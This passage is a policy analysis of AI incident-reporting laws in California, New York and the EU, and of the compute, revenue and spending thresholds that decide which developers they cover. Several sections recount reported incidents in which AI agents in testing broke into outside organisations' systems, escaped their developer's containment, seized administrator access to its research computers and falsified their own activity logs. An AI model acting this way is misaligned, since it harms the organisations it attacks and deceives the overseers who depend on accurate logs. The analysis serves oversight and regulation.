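*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident. Only California's law was in force in the summer of 2026.

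The incident must involve a frontier model. OpenAI describes the model mainly responsible for the July attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may well qualify, but the company gave no compute figure. The model can qualify even though OpenAI never meant to release it. New York's reporting form includes a question about whether an incident arose from internal use, according to IRMI, a risk management publisher.

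The two events compare with the definition as follows:

| Kind of incident | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Access to, changes to or theft of model weights, resulting in death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No, because the damage was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion | No |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt | No |
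| Deception of the developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, showing materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable | Almost certainly not |

An incident must satisfy all three parts of the deception clause. One is that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, one could still argue that the agents had simply used every available means to finish their task, since public reports did not show whether they had tried to hide anything. In August, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, reported that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. A court might hesitate to say that a program intends to deceive, but a false log misleads the person who reads it whether or not the program intended that.

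The deception must also have happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior." Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably meets this condition, and their reading is better. "This behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, and OpenAI had set its models to hack and switched off their usual safety filters. But under that reading, a developer could avoid reporting almost any deception by pointing out that it was testing some other ability.

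The hardest requirement to satisfy is materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the attack meets it, because it hurt nobody, cost little and fell far short of the scale of disaster the law describes. Most improvements in a model's abilities also raise the possible damage, so a loose reading would cover too much. But the law's list of catastrophic dangers includes unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control, and these agents did both, attacking a real company. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot." The clause requires increased risk rather than actual harm, and it would add little to the law if only a near-disaster could satisfy it. On the evidence available since August, there is a good case that OpenAI had to report.

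California's officials disagreed. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold." METR and Redwood published their findings about the logs 16 days later, so the office could reasonably reconsider.

The Medicare breach is a much weaker case. The agent got around the Australian website's restrictions, but there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI. It would also be hard to argue that access to aggregate health statistics shows a greater risk of mass death. Under the state laws, a break-in at another organisation that hurts nobody is reportable only if the model also deceived its own developer and the episode shows a greater risk of catastrophe.

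### Was either event a serious incident in the EU?

The European Commission's guidelines treat serious security breaches connected with a model, such as cyberattacks, as reportable even if nobody is injured. This category is better read as including attacks that a model carries out on others, because one of the guidelines' examples is a model that copies its own weights to an outside machine. It could also be read as covering only attacks on the developer, because the AI Act separately requires developers to protect their models and machines.

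The Hugging Face attack probably qualifies under both readings. The agents had also gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own research computers before OpenAI stopped them. The Medicare breach qualifies only under the broad reading, and only if the Commission considers it serious. It fits none of the other categories well, since it caused no known injury or lasting damage and OpenAI found no sign that the model had taken personal information.

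OpenAI could still argue that the Act does not cover models in testing, a question on which lawyers disagree. It could also argue that an intrusion in Australia poses no risk at EU level. The second argument would not help with an incident in May, when OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, according to a Reuters report that Mission Local cites.

### The clocks

The calculation of how much sooner OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach is hypothetical, because New York's law was not in force and the breach probably falls outside all the state definitions. The calculation also assumes that OpenAI learned of the breach on 12 August, although its security team may have known slightly earlier.

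| Rule | First report due | Time before the actual email |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 15 August | 26 days |
| EU Code of Practice, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | 24 days |
| California, 15 days | 27 August | 14 days |

OpenAI took 29 days to report the breach after recording it, nearly twice as long as California would have allowed and almost ten times as long as New York would have. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June to 10 September. (The true figure is 83, because the start date is American and the end date is Australian.) About 55 of those days had passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and a shorter deadline would not have reduced that delay, because a reporting deadline doesn't start until the developer knows about the incident.

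State law also requires a developer to report to a state office, but nothing in the incident reporting rules requires it to tell the victim. OpenAI could have filed in New York on 15 August and left Services Australia uninformed until September. New York's office could have passed the report on, but would not have had to. In Europe the report goes to the AI Office. Arnold and Llerena note that the office can share confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements. A direct duty to warn the victim would help a hacked agency more than any of these deadlines.

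In the Hugging Face case, the reporting deadlines would have changed little if they ran from 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection. New York would have required a report by 23 July, the EU's Code by 25 July and California by 4 August, but OpenAI had already disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

The late May warning could have triggered New York's reporting period, which starts when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. If what one team saw in May counted as OpenAI's knowledge and amounted to a reportable incident, the report would have been due by early June, more than a month before the attack. OpenAI could argue that nobody had yet seen evidence of catastrophic risk. The act does not specify whose knowledge inside a company counts, and it would be useful for New York's office to settle that by regulation.

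### What the companies actually reported

OpenAI and Anthropic both filed incident reports with the EU, which Virkkunen found incomplete, but it is unclear which incidents they covered.

It is also unclear whether any developer has reported an incident under California's SB 53, because the reports are confidential. Snow's testimony shows that the state thought OpenAI had no duty to report the July attack, but it does not establish whether OpenAI reported it anyway. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

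The public therefore learned about the July attack from what Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to publish. OpenAI published a lot and let METR and Redwood investigate. But it limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. Their investigation could not establish who at OpenAI knew what in May.

A mandatory report might not have helped with that question either, since the state laws require little more than a short description. Arnold and Llerena would also want to know how the company detected the problem, how long it took to stop it and whether similar incidents had happened before.

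First reports can also be wrong. In its email to Services Australia, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). By then it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Services Australia had initially rated the impact of the breach as low.

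On 16 September, OpenAI published its own rules for reporting misaligned behavior. It promised to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed minor investigation. The rules allow more time for cases that affect another organisation. Waiting to publish is sensible if attackers could exploit a flaw that the victim has not fixed, but that doesn't justify waiting 29 days to tell the victim privately.

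### What a register could have added

Officials already knew that OpenAI trained frontier models. New York's disclosure statement would have given them the company's owners and contacts, but no information about the model that led the July attack. The fuller register that McKernon and colleagues designed in 2024 would also have missed the model, because it required an entry only before public deployment and OpenAI never planned to release this one.

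A register might have saved some time between 16 July, when Hugging Face announced the intrusion, and 20 July, when OpenAI realised its agents were responsible. With a current list of emergency contacts, an official could have called every frontier developer on the first day and asked each to check its logs. That would have saved four days at most, and by then Hugging Face had already stopped the attack.

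Australia's main problem was that OpenAI's message to the government sat in a general inbox. Governments could publish a staffed contact point for AI developers, which would be cheap and would not require a register.

A register would have given officials a chance of preventing the attack only if it had covered models from the start of training and recorded how the developer contained them. Officials could then have asked in June whether any agents had got around those restrictions. But a company that had not recognised the danger might still have given a reassuring answer.

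California's confidential summaries of risks from internal use could also alert officials to an unreleased model before anything goes wrong. They would have helped in this case only if OpenAI had assessed the model and taken the May warning seriously.

### Proposals to widen the duty

Arnold and Llerena, like the sponsors of the federal FRONTIER Act, would make stolen weights and loss of control reportable even when nobody is hurt. Arnold and Llerena would also cover unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures, and let regulators adjust the list. Their best argument is that a company often can't tell whether an agent deceived it, or whether the risk has grown, until it has investigated, but under the present laws the duty to report depends on the answers. They suggest that a developer could send a simple notice first and the details after it has contained the problem.

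The emergency office replies that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable." This concern is fair when a company runs billions of tests. OpenAI's review of its activity in Australia shows how reportable incidents could be separated from the rest. Besides the Medicare portal, the review identified three other public bodies. At one, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents tried and failed to get past access controls, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public. At the Victorian health department, OpenAI was unsure whether the agents should have been able to see the data they retrieved.

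A workable rule would require a prompt report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's system, even if nobody is harmed. Failed attempts could go in a quarterly summary. The Medicare breach would clearly require a prompt report. In doubtful cases like the Victorian one, the developer should have to check with the system's owner, who would then at least know about the incident.

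Australia plans to go further. On 10 November Albanese accepted a review's recommendation that AI companies must report misaligned behavior and cyber incidents, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A new regulator would enforce the duty with penalties, and the government plans to introduce the bill in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a reporting law and acknowledged that they currently decide whether to notify anyone.

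None of these changes would have shortened the 55 days it took OpenAI to notice the Medicare breach, but its proposal that California require monitoring during training and testing might have. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the cost of monitoring could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he also thought such safeguards might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). California exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from SB 53's heavier duties, and could do the same here. It would be safer to base the exemption on what a model can do and whether it can reach outside systems, because a small company's agent can break into a hospital too.

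## Which organisations the rules cover

Most laws on frontier AI place their heaviest duties on a few large developers, because legislators want to spare small companies the paperwork and regulators with few experts can't monitor everyone. Nobody can measure how dangerous a model will be before it is trained, so the laws use other criteria: training compute, the developer's revenue, its spending on AI development, an official judgment of what the model can do, or the number of people who use it. A developer can be far below the threshold for one criterion and far above the threshold for another.

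### Four developers compared

Take four imaginary developers whose finances have been steady for three years:

- A trained its largest model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It earns $20 billion a year and spends $6 billion a year on AI development.
- B used 2 × 10^26 operations. It earns $200 million a year from a coding assistant and spends $2 billion a year on AI research, most of it investors' money.
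- C publishes its models' weights. Its largest model took 4 × 10^25 operations. It earns $20 million a year and spends $150 million.
- D is a university that trained a model with 1.5 × 10^25 operations. At the chip rental price assumed earlier for Plover, the run cost about $17 million.

The table below applies three laws, a federal bill and a developer's proposal to different organisations. The proposal is from Anthropic (2026), which suggested in June that federal duties should cover companies that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

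| Test | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties, unless the model is only for research |
| California | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer | Not covered | Not covered |
| New York | Large frontier developer; must register | Frontier developer; need not register | Not covered | Not covered |
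| FRONTIER Act | Very large frontier developer; must register | Large frontier developer; must register | Not covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic's proposal | Covered | Covered because of its spending | Not covered | Not covered |

Anthropic has since sent members of Congress a draft bill based on its proposal. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) gives the thresholds in the proposal but not those in the bill, which may differ.

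The choice of test matters most for B. Its model took two thirds as much compute as A's and twice the American threshold, so there is little reason to think it is much safer than A's. But because B's sales are well under $500 million, California and New York only require it to publish a short transparency report and report critical safety incidents, without a frontier AI framework. The FRONTIER Act would count the $6 billion that B spent over three years, so B would have to write a framework, register and hire an auditor every year.

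The June draft of the FRONTIER Act used a revenue threshold of $500 million, according to Hendrix, and would have exempted B, as California does. The July bill requires only $50 million of revenue over three years, together with $1 billion of spending. Broadband Breakfast and Lau and colleagues mention no further change to these tests in their accounts of the November revision.

Even under the $50 million condition, B would have escaped the added duties if it had spent the same $6 billion without launching a product, because it would have had no revenue. A thief could still have stolen its weights. Anthropic's proposal would cover such a company because it applies to developers with either enough revenue or enough spending. Congress could get the same result by dropping the revenue condition for large developers.

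None of the American tests covers C or D, while the EU's covers both. Covering D may be excessive, since D has a good chance of persuading the Commission that its model is not among the most advanced. C's exemption in America is harder to defend than D's, because C publishes its weights and nobody can recall them afterwards.

### Revenue and spending

Revenue shows roughly whether a company can afford to comply, and officials can check it in the accounts, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do. The state laws also count all of a company's revenue, so a supermarket chain that trained one frontier model would count as a large frontier developer even if it sold no AI. Anthropic's proposal would count only revenue from AI.

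A developer can keep its revenue down by selling through an independent distributor. Suppose a distributor sells $900 million of access to B's model and pays B $200 million for the rights. As long as neither company controls the other, B's revenue is $200 million. The heavier duties can also start late, because New York's test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. If B's revenue rose to $600 million during 2027, those duties would begin only in January 2028.

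Spending is a better sign of ambition than revenue, because a company has to pay for research before it can sell anything. The FRONTIER Act would recalculate total spending every month and count amounts "paid or incurred" however accountants classify them, so a company could not lower its total by recording its chips as a long-term investment. It might still get cheap computing time from a cloud company in exchange for shares and then dispute the value of the chips it used.

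The bill also counts spending on security and evaluation. A developer that had spent $995 million could therefore become a large frontier developer by buying $5 million of safety tests. Few companies would skip tests for that reason, but excluding these costs would remove the incentive to do so.

A spending test will miss laboratories that do good work cheaply, as C might, and will miss more of them as training costs fall. The exact amounts are also somewhat arbitrary. An earlier Anthropic proposal put the cutoff on the order of $100 million in revenue, or $1 billion in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. A company with $200 million in revenue and $900 million in research spending would have met the earlier revenue test but meets neither condition in the proposal of June 2026.

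Representative Jayapal's charter proposal sorts companies by market value. Those worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, and smaller ones would apply to a new federal authority. Because market value reflects investors' expectations, a company could reach $1 billion long before it had large sales. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't define "AI company", so it is unclear which companies would need a charter.

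### How well compute tracks capability

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, sets out much of the evidence against compute thresholds. Supporters of the 10^26 threshold expected it to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. Many people also expected OpenAI's next frontier model to be much larger. Instead, in September 2024, the company released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models in mathematics and coding.

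The smaller model, o1-mini, was almost certainly below the threshold. A paper from Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, suggested that it had about 100 billion parameters. By the formula given earlier, a model of that size would need roughly 170 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, about 11 times as many as Plover was trained on. A few months later, OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding.

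These models also do better when they have longer to work on a question. If a customer has Plover write ten million tokens of reasoning while it looks for a flaw in a bank's software, the model performs about 8 × 10^18 operations, none of which count toward its training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite an OpenAI researcher, Noam Brown, who claimed in a lecture that reasoning was like making a model's methods 100,000 times more efficient. That figure is too large to rely on without better evidence, but even a tenfold gain would let a model trained with 10^25 operations match one trained with 10^26.

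Better training methods have a similar effect. At the slower rate of improvement that McKernon and colleagues reported in 2024, C could use 4 × 10^25 operations in 2027 to match a model that took 10^26 in 2026, and still have no duty under the American rules.

The evidence on distillation, in which a rival copies a model's abilities by training on its answers, is less precise. Anthropic wants developers to watch for such attacks and report them to the government and to one another. This suggests that the company considers the copies valuable, but it doesn't show how close they come to the original.

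Outsiders often can't calculate a closed model's compute. The parameter counts for o1 and o1-mini come from a single paper, may have been released by accident, and may be wrong. A regulator that relied on such estimates could easily misjudge a model's compute by a factor of two or three, so it needs the power to demand the developer's own figures.

Applying those figures still requires deciding which computation to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computation used to produce practice data or spent on failed runs. The European Commission answered both questions in guidelines issued the same month. Some of the paper's other questions are harder. If a model keeps learning from its users after release, its training never ends. If a developer uses a more efficient design invented by a covered model to train a successor with 10^25 operations, the successor may be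 more capable than the original and still fall outside the American laws.

This evidence is a good reason not to treat a model below the threshold as safe. It is a weaker reason to abandon compute as the measure, because a developer knows before training how much compute it will use, and Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that nobody has found a better property of models to use. The threshold needs frequent revision, both up and down, because cheaper chips also put more harmless models like D's above it. The FRONTIER Act would require a review every two years but allow only increases.

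### Judging capability directly

A law could define its scope by what a model can do, covering, for example, any model that can hack into a bank unaided. It would then cover small but dangerous models and exempt large but harmless ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this test would work badly on its own because experts disagree about how to recognise some dangerous traits, such as a tendency to deceive, and a model may acquire them halfway through training, when they are hardest to measure.

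A developer would also have a reason not to test its models properly. If a high score on a hacking test brought new duties, C could avoid them by never running the test, or by running it without the tools a serious attacker would use. The trigger works only if somebody else can test the model, or if developers must run the test even when they are not covered.

The EU can designate models below its compute threshold, which is a sensible compromise because the threshold covers the obvious cases early and designation can cover the rest. Anthropic likewise suggests adding a capability threshold later, as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, and wants an agency to review the coverage rules at least once a year.

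### Public reach and South Korea's law

The number of users shows how many people a failure could affect. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare a widely used AI system to a large bank because a single hidden flaw in a system that hundreds of millions of people and companies depend on could cause failures across the economy, even if the model could never build a weapon. China's filing system rests on a similar idea, and the EU treats 10,000 business users as a sign of high impact. However, a user count does not reveal whether a model with few users is dangerous, and users are hard to count when customers build the model into their own products or run published weights on their own machines.

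South Korea uses both reach and compute. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. A foreign company that offers AI services there must appoint a local representative if it meets any one of three conditions, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026):

- worldwide revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($681 million) a year;
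- sales in South Korea of at least 10 billion won (about $6.8 million);
- at least a million daily users in the country.

OpenAI and Google met the test when the law took effect. B's worldwide revenue would be too low to require a representative, but B would need one once it sold $6.8 million of its coding assistant to Koreans.

The Korean act's safety duties for "high-performance AI" depend on technical criteria that include cumulative training compute. A 2025 draft of the implementing decree set the compute threshold at 10^26 operations, as in the American state laws. The government believed in January that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Yet Anthropic had published a framework for California's law a month earlier, which suggests that it had trained or begun to train a model above 10^26.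 Either the act's other criteria excluded such models or the government had no reliable compute figures for them.

The penalties are small. The ministry first orders a company to correct a violation and can fine it up to 30 million won (about $20,000) if it ignores the order. The maximum fine is 0.003% of the revenue at which a foreign company needs a representative. The government also promised at least a year without investigations or penalties, so the law has so far served mostly as a guide to what the government may enforce later.

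### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that laws specify which companies they cover, rather than which models. Their sample rule would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House's science and technology office.

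Supporters of regulating companies rather than individual models mainly argue that many risks come from the company as a whole. A spy might steal a training method and use it to build a powerful model abroad. An insider might sabotage the systems that monitor a company's AI agents. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if a capable agent that lacks knowledge of pathogens is combined with a weaker model trained on dangerous biological data. A hundred small models can be used together on a task while each remains far below the compute threshold.

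They compare AI to finance, where a change in a bank's conduct can suddenly make a safe product risky. A medicine, by contrast, normally doesn't become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve each one separately. AI products change constantly, and developers build new ones by adjusting and combining old ones, so a law that requires a report on each "new model" must define "new". If a developer instead had to report on all its models at regular intervals, and before any decision likely to make them much more capable, nobody would need to decide whether a release was a new model or a new version of an old one.

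Ball and Ramakrishnan address two objections to their approach. First, a company might divide its research among several subsidiaries to keep each under $1 billion. They reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that such a trick would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. Second, dangerous abilities might spread to many developers with small budgets. They accept that their approach would then be insufficient and that they have no very good answer, but they suggest spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure.

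The second concession matters because C is already a mild case of the problem. A test based only on spending would not cover C even if its next model could help a novice make a nerve agent.

A spending test also needs a definition of the research that counts. The sample rule refers to models with adaptability or reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". A company with dozens of AI projects could argue for years about which of them have that aim, but it can at least calculate its compute. Officials also know when to pay attention if the threshold is tied to a training run. The EU's AI Office would learn about Plover before training began, whereas from a spending test it would learn only that Tern was a big company.

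In practice the two approaches have moved closer together. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept, as a sensible intermediate step, a law that uses a model's compute as the trigger and then regulates the whole company. The California and New York laws do much the same, since a single frontier model brings a large developer's internal procedures under them. The difference between the approaches would matter if A stopped training very large models and ran thousands of small ones together. A law could handle that by covering developers that pass either a compute threshold or a high spending threshold, which would also keep B covered if its next model were smaller.

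### How many companies pass the thresholds

All these tests cover few companies at present. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms were developing frontier systems in 2025. Hendrix reports that the $500 million test in the June draft of the federal bill would have covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, among others. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* also expects Anthropic's test to apply to a small number of companies. The compute threshold in Anthropic's test is a tenth of the American one, but the financial conditions exclude laboratories like C.

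There is no reliable public count of the models trained with more than 10^25 or 10^26 operations, because developers seldom publish how much compute they used. New York's register won't provide one, since it lists only companies.

### Open weights, modifiers and affiliates

Revenue and spending tests are especially lenient toward developers that publish their weights. C gives away its main product, so its revenue is a poor measure of how many people use that product. Lighter treatment has advantages, since open models let small companies and independent researchers work without permission from a large developer. Still, a modest duty would suit C better than either the full European rules or none. Before publishing the weights of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, any developer should have to test it for a few dangerous abilities and keep the results. That would cost little compared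 with a $45 million training run.

The American laws can fail to cover a business that modifies someone else's model. Suppose Heron, the engineering company from the earlier example, downloads C's model and adds 7 × 10^25 operations of training. The finished model has taken 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but neither company has used more than 10^26. New York defines a frontier developer as a person who uses or intends to use the statutory amount of computing power, according to the National Law Review, so the finished model may be a frontier model even though neither company is a frontier developer. In the EU, Heron would become the provider, because it used more than a third as much compute as the original training.

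The simplest solution is to count all the compute used to train the model and place the duties on whoever did the latest substantial training. The rules would need to set a minimum for "substantial", such as the EU's one third. Otherwise, a shop that spent $500 adapting a frontier model to its catalogue would count as a frontier developer.

Like the state laws, the FRONTIER Act counts affiliates together so that B can't hide money in a subsidiary, but its wording has a mistake. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines an affiliate as a company that controls another "through an intermediary", or is linked to it through one in a similar way. Read literally, this leaves out subsidiaries that B owns directly, so B could move most of its research spending into them and fall below $1 billion. A court might look past the wording, because the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office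 makes it plain that the whole group is meant to count, but adding "directly or" would remove the doubt.

No affiliate rule covers investors that do not control the developer. A cloud company could own 40% of B, supply all of B's chips and sell B's model without having any of its own revenue counted.

### Foreign developers, universities and internal use

The main laws don't exempt developers based abroad. The National Law Review notes that New York's law covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, wherever the developer has its headquarters. The law is harder to enforce against a developer with no American office or property.

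South Korea and the EU both require a local representative, which at least gives officials someone to contact. The register of foreign developers in the draft bill from Sen. Blackburn's office would do the same. For a company that sells through American app stores or cloud providers, a ban on selling unregistered models would be more effective, because the stores and providers have to obey American courts.

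Universities rarely train models at this scale, though a rich one could afford D's $17 million run. New York exempts academic research by accredited colleges and universities in the state, but apparently not by those elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act's definitions contain no exception for universities.

The revenue test could have the odd result of classing a university that sells no AI as a large frontier developer. A university with a teaching hospital may take in several billion dollars a year from patients and students, so it could qualify if it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and New York's exemption didn't apply. The FRONTIER Act would treat it more leniently unless it had also spent $1 billion on AI. A research exemption is reasonable while the model stays on the university's machines, but it should end when the university publishes the weights, since a thief or a terrorist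 can use them as easily as a company's.

Any test based on customers has difficulty covering models that a company uses only internally. California and New York avoid this problem by defining a frontier developer by the training it does, and the FRONTIER Act covers models that a company uses in commerce as well as those it offers to others. Anthropic's proposal would require developers to describe any models they use only internally that are "substantially riskier" than the ones they sell, and developers would make that comparison themselves.

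Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that uses a powerful model only to make money on the financial markets. It would have no users, so a test based on user numbers would miss it. A spending test would cover it if officials knew it existed.
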